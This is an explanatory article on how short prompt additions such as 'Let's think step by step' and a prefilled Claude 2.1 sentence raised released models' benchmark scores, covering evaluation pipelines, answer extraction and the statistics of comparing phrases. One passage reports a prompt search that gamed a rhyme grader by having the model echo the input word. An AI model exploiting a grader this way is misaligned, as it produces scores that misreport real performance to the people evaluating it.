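# Short prompt additions that sharply raised the scores of released language models

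## What is a prompt addition, and how can it change a score?

A prompt addition, or trigger phrase, is a short piece of text added to a language model's input to change how the model answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" after each arithmetic word problem in a set, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. In December 2023, Anthropic placed one sentence at the start of its Claude 2.1 model's reply and raised the model's score on finding a fact in a long document from 27% to 98%, as the blogger Willison (2023) reported in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*.

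Neither edit changed the model. To understand how a few words could change a score that much, it helps to know how a language model produces text and what a tester then does with it.

### How added words change everything after them

A language model estimates which text is likely to follow the text it has so far. It works in tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. For a reply made of tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

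```
P(reply | prompt) = P(y1 | prompt)
                  × P(y2 | prompt, y1)
                  × P(y3 | prompt, y1, y2)
                  × ...
```

The prompt appears in every factor, so changing it can shift the probability of every token in the reply. Each factor after the first also includes the reply's earlier tokens. If an added phrase changes the first token, the second token depends on both a different prompt and a different first token, and the replies with and without the phrase can become very different.

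Suppose a prompt contains this question: "Someone buys four boxes of twelve pencils and gives away nineteen. How many are left?" If the prompt ends with "A:", the most likely next token may well be a number, which the model has to produce without writing out any steps. If it ends with "A: Let's think step by step.", a sentence about the boxes is a more natural continuation than a bare number. The model will then probably write "48", the total number of pencils, before its final answer, and that answer depends on the text already written.

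A decoding rule determines how a model picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Kojima and colleagues used it throughout, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same reply, and any difference between two replies comes from the difference between their prompts.

In practice, serving software can also change a model's output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the routine that computes one part of the network, the attention step, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text often contains the same answer, but scores can change too. Verma cites a survey in which the same model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points across five software engines. That is a large variation when comparing two similar models, but far less than the 61 and 71 points that the two prompt additions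 gained.

### Kinds of prompt, and where an addition can sit

A prompt is the text that a model receives and then continues or answers. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts a few before the question so the model can infer the task and the answer format. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. A tester can get a model to do this with worked examples that include their reasoning or, as in 2022, with a single phrase.

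All of this has to fit into the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in per request (Engadget, *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt*). Claude 2.1's limit was 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) equates to roughly 150,000 words, or more than 500 pages. The nine-word sentence that Anthropic added takes up very little of that space.

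An addition can go in any of the bracketed places below. The user supplies everything to the left of the arrow, and the model writes what comes after it.

```
              REQUEST                  |             REPLY

|
[before]  document, question  [after]  |  [opening words]  ---> model continues
```

Text before the question is often a general instruction or a role for the model to play. Text after the question can specify the kind of answer wanted, such as one that begins with a quotation from the document. Opening words are the start of the reply itself rather than an instruction, and the model has to continue from them.

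Opening words that the user supplies for the model's reply are usually called a prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains that the reply continues from where the supplied text leaves off. An earlier version of that guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, gives an example of a one-character prefill. The user asks for a product's name, size, price and colour as JSON, a data format whose objects begin with a curly bracket, and supplies that bracket as the start of the reply. The model then goes straight to the product's name, because a polite introductory sentence is no longer a likely continuation.

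Both of the famous additions were the opening words of the model's answer. Kojima and colleagues used the template "Q: [X]. A: [T]", where [X] is the question and [T] is the trigger phrase. The 2022 model took a single undivided stretch of text, and only the convention of writing "A:" marked where the request ended and the reply began. Claude 2.1 had a labelled place for the assistant's reply, and Anthropic put "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" there. Willison describes that sentence as going at the end of the prompt, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* puts it at the beginning of the response. Both are right, because the user supplies the start of the response as the last part of the prompt.

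Nobody can repeat the Claude 2.1 edit in its original form on a current Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward reject a request that ends in a prefilled reply, though earlier models still accept one. A user can instead move the sentence into the request and ask the model to begin its reply with it. The Decoder suggested in its report on Claude 2.1 that this change should have a similar effect. That is plausible, but it would need its own test because the prompt is different.

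### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a procedure for putting them to a model and marking the results. The tester chooses a model and a prompt template, which puts the same words around every question. A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into a reply. An answer-extraction rule then reduces the reply, which may be several sentences long, to one answer. Kojima and colleagues, for example, took the first number in the model's answer text, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. Finally, a marking rule compares the extracted answer with the correct one.

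With the questions, the decoding rule and the marking rule held fixed, the score is a function of three things:

```
accuracy(model, prompt, extraction)

      number of questions whose extracted answer is correct
  =   -----------------------------------------------------
                  total number of questions
```

A prompt addition changes the prompt but not the model or the way answers are extracted. If a is the addition, the gain is accuracy(model, prompt + a, extraction) minus accuracy(model, prompt, extraction). In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the score as a chain of functions that runs from the dataset through prompt, inference and extraction to the final average. They conclude that a score depends on the whole chain.

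The other steps in that chain can change a score as much as the prompt can. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The released code for one benchmark stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes reasoning before its answer, and a line break in that reasoning cut it off, so the tester received empty replies. When the auditors let the model finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, its score rose by 85.9 points, more than the gain from either famous prompt addition.

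Verma tested how the rule for extracting answers affects scores by scoring the same replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems in three ways. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, based on equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. Prompt additions that make a model show its working put more numbers in the reply, which creates more chances for a loose rule to pick up the wrong one. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that scores also depend strongly on extraction rules for models that reason at length before answering.

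The limit on output length also affects the score. On the same problems, Verma's model scored 0.08% when it could write at most eight tokens and 93.18% when it could write 1,024. "Let's think step by step" would not help under the eight-token limit, and a tester who tried it there would wrongly conclude that the phrase does nothing.

An addition can raise a score by leading the model to a right answer it would otherwise have missed, or by leading it to put an answer in a form that the scoring procedure can read. The score alone does not distinguish these effects. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, shows how large the second effect can be. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested it on easy school science questions in two common prompt styles. It scored 72.4% in the "cloze" style, where the tester compares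 how probable the model finds the text of each possible answer. It scored 26.5% when the prompt listed the options with letters and asked for a letter, about what guessing among four options would give. After reading the model's outputs, Biderman and colleagues attributed the lower score to a failure to follow the format.

The same prompt can affect models differently, so a reader can't correct for it by adjusting every score by a fixed number of points. On a harder set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that the lettered style lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6% but raised Mistral-7B's from 50.1% to 72.4%. The order of worked examples can also matter. Verma gave one model the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

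### What published scores leave out

People who publish benchmark results usually name the model and the benchmark and give a number. In the notation above, they report accuracy(model) and drop the other two arguments. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. A combination counts even if only one setting is missing, so the figure does not mean that 96.5% of results come without a prompt. More worryingly, where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none.

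These omissions can mislead readers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B model, for which people have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The difference came from the testing software. A reader who didn't know that might think the scores belonged to two different models.

Partial disclosure can also mislead. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes papers that specify greedy decoding but omit the software engine and the limit on output length. Biderman and colleagues searched the technical reports for the Llama and Mistral models and could find no description of the prompt style used on the science questions, so they inferred it by trying several styles and seeing which one reproduced the published scores.

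### Which cases count

Plenty of things raise a model's score, and most of them are unsurprising. The cases of interest here meet three conditions.

A prompt addition leaves the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's probabilities. Further training on arithmetic problems therefore doesn't count as a prompt addition, even if it raises the score. Because the weights stay the same, anything the model does after the addition is something it could already do, given the right input.

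The addition is a phrase or a sentence. This excludes few-shot prompts with long worked solutions, which also leave the model's weights unchanged but have to be written for each kind of task. A short phrase takes almost no effort to try, so it is more puzzling when nobody has tried it.

The third condition is that the model had been released, meaning that the public was using it and outsiders could test it, before the better prompt became known. Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's public interface, most of them in April and May 2022. Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November 2023, and Willison wrote about the added sentence on 6 December. In the 2022 experiments, the same phrase also improved the scores of PaLM, a large Google model. Biderman and colleagues list PaLM among the models that outsiders have never had any access to, so it does not meet this condition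 and is only supporting evidence for the phrase.

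## What did "Let's think step by step" do to arithmetic scores in 2022?

The model whose score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% was text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. OpenAI announced it as one of the latest versions of GPT-3 on 15 March 2022, according to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, and offered it through its public interface. Anyone with an account could have typed the same five words into it for some weeks before Kojima and colleagues tested it.

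The method is called Zero-shot-CoT, short for zero-shot chain of thought. Besides adding the phrase, the tester has to prompt the model twice.

### Two prompts for each question

The reasoning prompt ends with "Let's think step by step." and the model continues from there. The answer prompt repeats that text, including the model's working, and adds a cue for the final answer. In the notation below, x is the question, z is the working, y is the answer text, and M(...) is the model's continuation of the text in brackets.

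```
Plain prompt:    y = M( x + "The answer (arabic numerals) is" )

Zero-shot-CoT:   z = M( x + "Let's think step by step." )
                 y = M( x + "Let's think step by step." + z
                          + "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" )
```

In one test problem, Megan gets 11 sweets from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and the model has to work out how long they will last if she eats 8 a day. Given the plain prompt, text-davinci-002 answered "3 days". When the tester added the phrase, the model wrote that Megan had 16 sweets in total and would have to divide them over two days, eight for each. The tester then sent back the question, the phrase and those sentences, followed by the cue, which the model correctly completed with "2".

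The answer prompt is there because free-form working can end anywhere. It also sometimes gets a correct answer from working that the model never finished. Kojima and colleagues limited each reply to 128 tokens, and on a problem about boxes of chocolates and caramels the model reached that limit mid-sentence, after it had worked out the total of 28. The answer prompt still produced 28. On a question about chocolate bars, the model began to set up an equation with an unknown x, reached the limit before solving it, and then answered $12 instead of the correct $18.

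The plain prompt also had a cue, which differed from the one in the answer prompt only by the word "Therefore". Both cues made a number the natural thing for the model to write next, so the plain score of 17.7% can't be explained simply by rambling output in which the marking program found no number. Rewording the cue did change the plain score, but only by a few points, compared with the gain of 61 points.

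### The questions and the models

The full study used 9,706 questions in 12 sets. Six sets contain arithmetic word problems. The rest test common sense and the ability to join letters, track coin flips, work out dates, and follow objects as people swap them. The trigger phrase stayed the same throughout, and only the cue for the final answer changed with the answer format. For five-option multiple-choice questions, for example, the cue specified a letter from A to E.

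The best-known results come from two of the arithmetic sets. MultiArith has 600 problems, averaging about 32 words, that each take more than one operation to solve. GSM8K is harder. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write its 8,500 problems, which each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The test set has 1,319 of these problems.

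Kojima and colleagues mention 13 models in their main text, but their appendix lists 17 because it adds three sizes of Google's PaLM and a second version of the largest InstructGPT model. The smallest model has about 0.3 billion parameters (weights) and the largest has 540 billion.

The paper reported no error bars, on the grounds that greedy decoding involves no randomness. The replies are indeed fixed, but the score still depends on the choice of problems, and a different 600 would have given a somewhat different one. At 78.7%, this uncertainty is about three points either way, which is too small to matter here.

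### The size of the gain

text-davinci-002 solved about 106 of the 600 MultiArith problems with the plain prompt and about 472 with "Let's think step by step" added. On GSM8K, the phrase raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%, or from about 137 problems to about 537, though the model still got most of the test wrong.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the scores of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The phrase was the best of 16 that Kojima and colleagues compared on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. PaLM came from a different company, so its gains help rule out the possibility that the phrase just happened to suit text-davinci-002.

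For PaLM on GSM8K they also published how the two prompts' right and wrong answers overlapped:

| | Right with the plain prompt | Wrong with the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the phrase** | 7.7% | 35.3% |
| **Wrong with the phrase** | 4.8% | 52.1% |

Adding "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM's score by about 30 points overall, but PaLM also got wrong more than a third of the 12.5% of problems it had answered correctly with the plain prompt. Some of these failures were a quirk of PaLM, which sometimes responded to the phrase by printing blank lines until it ran out of room. In others, its working was wrong. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after covering 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second. She has one hour left to walk 6 miles, so the answer is 6 miles per hour. PaLM divided the remaining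 distance by the target average speed, which gave her an hour and a half, and answered 4. It had answered 6 with the plain prompt, but it showed no working, so we can't tell whether it calculated the answer or guessed.

### Compared with examples and with training

In 2022 the usual way to improve a model's answers was to put examples in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tried plain examples, which give a question and its bare answer, and worked examples, which also show the steps. The worked examples came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who wrote eight of them by hand. These are the scores for text-davinci-002, in per cent:

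| What the prompt adds to the question | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the answer cue | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Two plain examples | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| Eight plain examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two worked examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples, each opening with the phrase | 92.8 | 51.5 |

The first two plain examples helped a bit, but going from two to eight changed almost nothing. This suggests that the model learned what it could from the first two, probably the format and the general kind of task. With eight plain examples, it still answered "3 days" to the problem about Megan's sweets.

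Eight worked examples raised scores more than the phrase did, but the phrase alone produced about four-fifths of that improvement on both tests. On GSM8K, two worked examples beat the phrase by 0.6 points, or about eight problems out of 1,319. Wei and colleagues tested the same model with the same eight examples and got similar scores of 91.7% and 46.9%.

The comparison with training is less fair, because the models differed in other ways. Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, meaning that they trained it further, on about 7,500 GSM8K problems with written solutions. It scored 33% on the test problems, against 40.7% for text-davinci-002 with the phrase. But they had started from the GPT-3 of 2020, while text-davinci-002 had the benefit of OpenAI's later training. The fine-tuned model had a different advantage, a calculator program that filled in the result whenever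 the model wrote out a sum in a special notation. Training also produced a higher score of 55% when Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best.

Still, the phrase upset some expectations about how large a model must be to do well on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems. PaLM, which is more than 18,000 times smaller, reached 70.1% with the phrase and a majority vote over 40 sampled chains of thought per problem.

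### Small models gained nothing

The phrase worked only on large models. The table gives MultiArith scores for two families of OpenAI models, in per cent, with the eight worked examples for comparison:

| Model | Plain prompt | Phrase | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 0.3 billion parameters | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Original GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
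| Original GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| InstructGPT, smallest | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| InstructGPT, second smallest | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| InstructGPT, middle | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| InstructGPT, text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Five older or smaller models from other families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, scored below 4% with either prompt. Four of them scored slightly lower with the phrase.

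The phrase got these models to write replies that looked like working but didn't help them solve the problems. GPT-2, asked about a boy called Todd who eats some of his sister's cupcakes, repeated a single sentence about Todd eating 32 cupcakes until it reached the output limit. GPT-J wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and carried on into the twenties, leaving every step empty. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 got further. Asked about two boxes of chocolates and five of caramels with four pieces in each, it wrote a solution in complete sentences, but multiplied four by four and five by five.

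The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 2020 solved about 20 of the 600 problems with the plain prompt and 114 with "Let's think step by step" added. That was about as many as text-davinci-002 solved with the plain prompt, so adding the phrase raised GPT-3's score about as much as two years of OpenAI's work on the model did.

With the phrase, the largest GPT-3 scored 19.0%, and the two versions of text-davinci scored 47.8% and 78.7%. Kojima and colleagues put all three models at 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT models, so the figure for text-davinci is a guess based on the names. If it is right, the differences in score must come from training rather than size. The better method also varied by model. Eight worked examples scored 25 points higher than the phrase on the original GPT-3 but 11 points lower on text-davinci-001.

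A small gain from the phrase does not prove that a model lacks the skill. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 2.1% to 2.4% and the 62-billion one from 7.0% to 10.5%. But when Wei and colleagues gave a PaLM model of the larger size their eight worked examples, it scored 29.9% on GSM8K and 73.7% on MultiArith, where it had scored 7.3% with eight plain examples. (This fits poorly with their own summary, which says that worked examples start to help at around 100 billion parameters.) The model could do a good deal of the arithmetic once it had seen how to set it out, but the phrase mostly failed to elicit that ability.

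### Why written steps help

All of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a token. The model has to do any working for that token within those layers. To answer the question about Megan's sweets directly, it needs to add 11 and 5, keep track of the 16, and divide by 8, all without writing anything down. With the phrase added, the model writes out its steps, so "16" becomes part of the text. It can then read the 16 just as it reads the 8 in the question, and it only has to do the division.

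Theoretical work offers reasons why writing out steps helps. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out one after another if it answers at once, but writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that written steps add little if they are very short relative to the input, but if their length grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can solve kinds of problem that, under standard assumptions, it could not solve before. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes the same benefit as memory, because a transformer has no store that it can update as it goes along, and the tokens it writes can serve as one.

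These results, however, concern problems that can grow without limit. A large model has plenty of layers for two or three operations, and text-davinci-002 solved 106 MultiArith problems without writing out any steps. For problems this small, written steps probably make an unreliable calculation fairly reliable, rather than making an impossible one possible. The theory gives a reason to expect a gain but can't predict one of 61 points.

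Experiments offer more direct evidence, and the most useful ones test parts of the chain of thought separately. Wei and colleagues did this with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, by changing what the eight examples showed. The scores are again in per cent. MAWPS is a collection of word problems that includes MultiArith.

| What the examples show | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
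| Dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning, then the answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

The dots test whether the model merely needs more tokens, and so more runs through its layers, before it answers. The model wrote one dot for each character in the equation that would solve the problem, and its score did not improve. Moving the reasoning to after the answer tests whether the explanations in the prompt work by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. If they did, they ought to help in either position, because the prompt contains the same explanations. They did not help when the model wrote its answer first, because the answer could no longer depend on the reasoning.

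Equations alone helped on MAWPS, where many of the problems are simple, but not on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think that the GSM8K questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation. That sounds right, although their example is odd. A ping-pong player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, and LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation misreads the question by taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. But it happens to equal 9, the right answer, so LaMDA got the question wrong because it miscalculated the sum.

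With suitable training, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports, transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens on certain problems whose parts they can work on in parallel. Extra computation can therefore help by itself. But LaMDA, in the result with dots, was working from eight examples in a prompt rather than from such training.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply long numbers by writing out each digit's product and carry. Without these steps, the model began to struggle when both numbers had three digits. With them, it was almost always right, even when the steps contained only numbers and symbols. The researchers then changed single values in the middle of a calculation. In one case, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, which makes 59,451. When they replaced a carry of 2 with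 a 4, the model wrote 59,471, the result that the false carry would produce.

Altering a step did not always change the result. When the multiplier was 1, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the altered step. This was also a small model specially trained in one procedure, unlike text-davinci-002, which improvised its working in prose. Even so, the experiment shows that written working can affect the answer, whereas a higher score shows only that working and right answers go together.

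Fine-tuning results from Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that writing out steps raises scores. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its GSM8K score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Part of that fall may have happened because the calculator worked only on sums the model wrote out.

The best evidence for the phrase itself is the reasoning it produced. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of text-davinci-002's correct MultiArith answers and found sound reasoning in 94% of them, so few were right by luck. They also read 50 wrong answers and attributed 68% of them to logical errors.

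A tenth of the wrong answers came from one unnecessary step, often after the model had already reached the right result. In one problem, 15 people, eight of them children, go to a restaurant where adults pay $5 and children eat free. The model correctly calculated that meals for the seven adults would cost $35, but then added the number of children to that total and answered 43.

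## How much of that gain depended on the wording, the baseline and the task?

The rise from 17.7% to 78.7% comes from comparing one phrase with one plain prompt on one set of problems, MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues also published scores for other phrases, a second plain prompt and eleven more question sets, and other researchers soon added their own results. Most of the gain on MultiArith remains in these comparisons, but the phrase did not help on several other sets and lowered scores on a few tests.

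### Sixteen phrases on the same 600 problems

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases with text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. They called nine of them instructive, because these encourage written working, four misleading and three irrelevant. (They ran the misleading and irrelevant ones in August 2022, some months after the main experiments.) Scores are in per cent:

| Phrase | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
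| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Instructive | 55.7 |
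| The answer is after the proof. | Instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| *Plain prompt, no phrase* | | 17.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |
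| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |

Every instructive phrase beat the plain prompt by at least 28 points, and no other phrase beat it by more than about one. The gain therefore depended on a phrase that got the model started on the problem, not on the exact five words of the winning phrase. "First," worked almost as well as the winner without mentioning thought or steps. After "First," the model is in the middle of a sentence, and a natural way to finish it is to name something to calculate. On the problem about Megan's sweets, text-davinci-002 wrote that it needed the total, found 16, and correctly answered two days.

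"Let's think" is also an unfinished sentence, but it can end in many more ways. On the same problem, the model continued it with "about this in terms of days", immediately concluded that Megan would receive sweets for 16 days, and answered 16.

The irrelevant phrases serve as a control because Kojima and colleagues tested them with the same two prompts as the best-performing phrase, giving the model the same chance to write something before it answered. The model still did no better than with the plain prompt, so neither the second request nor the extra words explains the gain. Some of its correct answers were luck. After the remark about the restaurant, it wrote that Megan's sweets would last 2.2 days and then gave the correct answer, 2.

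"Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" may be the most telling entry, because it contains the whole winning phrase and scored 18.7%. On Megan's problem, the model followed the instruction by writing a few steps, arriving at three days, calling this incorrect and answering four. Whether the five words improve an answer therefore depends on the words around them.

### How much of the difference between phrases is noise?

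Kojima and colleagues compared the phrases on the same 600 problems that supplied the headline score, and the best of several scores is usually a little lucky. The standard error gives the size of that luck. It estimates how far a score would typically move if the tester drew a different sample of similar questions:

```
SE(p)           =  sqrt( p × (1 - p) / n )

SE(difference)  =  sqrt( SE(p1)² + SE(p2)² )
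```

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily come from the choice of questions.

"Let's think step by step" scored 78.7% on 600 questions, with a standard error of 1.7 points. It beat "First," by 1.4 points and "Let's think about this logically" by 4.2, but each difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so these results are not enough to rank the three phrases. All three scored more than 56 points above the plain prompt, so the choice among them hardly affects the main result.

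Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a program to search for a better phrase. They collected working that the model had written after "Let's think step by step" on the original 12 tasks, and threw out any that led to a wrong answer. A language model then proposed phrases beginning with "Let's", and the program looked for the one that made the remaining working most probable:

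```
best phrase  =  the t that maximises   Σ  log P( z_i | x_i + t )

i
```

In this formula, x_i is a question, z_i is correct working for it, and t is a candidate phrase. The winning phrase began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ended "to be sure we have the right answer." Its resemblance to the 2022 phrase is unsurprising, because that phrase had produced all the working that the program was meant to match.

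With text-davinci-002, the new phrase scored higher on both arithmetic sets:

| Test | Questions | 2022 phrase | Searched phrase | Difference | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Neither difference reaches two standard errors. That calculation is a bit too strict, because it treats the scores as coming from separate samples, when both phrases were tested on the same questions. The 3.3-point lead on MultiArith amounts to 20 problems. That lead would be hard to attribute to chance if fewer than about 100 problems were solved with one phrase but not the other. The two totals alone aren't enough to work out that number.

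The new phrase also had an advantage that it would not have on fresh problems, because the search that found it used worked solutions from the same tasks that supplied its test scores. Even so, it improved on the old phrase in only six of the 12 tasks, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it is hard for a general phrase to raise scores on two of the tasks, joining letters and following swapped objects.

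Automatic searches can also find wordings that exploit the marking. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that would make text-davinci-002 produce rhymes. An instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%, while one to write a function that returns a piece of text with its first letter capitalised scored 100%. Given the second instruction, the model repeated the input word, which the marking program accepted because every word rhymes with itself.

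### "Take a deep breath"

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search at Google DeepMind that produced a famous phrase. The researchers asked one language model to invent phrases and tested them on another. In each round, the researchers gave the first model the 20 best phrases so far, their scores and three sample problems, and it wrote eight new phrases meant to score higher. They then scored the new phrases on about 260 GSM8K training problems.

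The model that answered the problems was PaLM 2-L, which Google had not yet trained to follow instructions. In round 107 the search came up with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." These are PaLM 2-L's scores on the full GSM8K test, in per cent, with each phrase at the start of the answer:

| Phrase | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |
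| Break this down. | 79.9 |
| Let's do the math! | 76.3 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues' phrase | 58.8 |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4 |
| No phrase | 34.0 |

"Take a deep breath" beat the 2022 phrase by 8.4 points, or about five standard errors. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, even allowing for Yang and colleagues' selection of the phrases with the highest test scores. But there is no sign that mentioning a breath mattered. "Break this down." scored only 0.3 points lower, a difference of about four problems, and the search had produced "Let's do the math!" about a hundred rounds earlier.

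The bottom half of the table makes it harder to draw a general rule. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." reads like a blend of two other phrases in the table, yet it scored 11 points below one and 22 below the other. Encouraging written steps had been enough for a large gain on text-davinci-002, but on PaLM 2-L, two phrases that both asked for steps scored 31 points apart. Yang and colleagues report such gaps without explaining them.

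The ranking of the phrases also changed with the model. Zhou and colleagues' phrase scored slightly higher than "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002, but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. On text-bison, a related Google model with instruction training, it led again, by 65.6% to 64.4%. Text-bison already scored 56.8% with no phrase, so there was much less to gain.

Good phrases were also hard to guess. Yang and colleagues had a model write 50 phrases in one go, with only one score to learn from, that of "Let's solve the problem." None of the 50 beat that phrase on the training problems.

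### A different cue for the plain prompt

The size of a gain depends just as much on the starting score. Kojima and colleagues ran their tests with two versions of the cue that asks for the final answer. The default named the answer format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is" for yes-or-no questions, while the alternative was "The answer is" for every task.

In the table, the score with the default cue comes before the slash. The fourth column gives the gain with the default cue, and the last gives the gain when the plain prompt and the phrase are each paired with whichever cue gave it the higher score. All scores are percentages for text-davinci-002.

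| Question set | Plain prompt | With the phrase | Gain, default cue | Gain, better cue for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 / 22.7 | 78.7 / 79.3 | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 / 12.5 | 40.7 / 40.5 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 22.4 / 22.4 | 33.5 / 31.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 58.8 / 58.7 | 62.1 / 63.7 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 74.6 / 78.7 | 78.0 / 78.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
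| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2 / 77.0 | 69.6 / 74.7 | -2.6 | -2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 / 72.6 | 64.6 / 64.0 | -4.2 | -8.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 12.7 / 54.3 | 54.8 / 52.3 | 42.1 | 0.5 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 / 33.6 | 67.5 / 61.8 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 31.3 / 29.7 | 52.4 / 52.9 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
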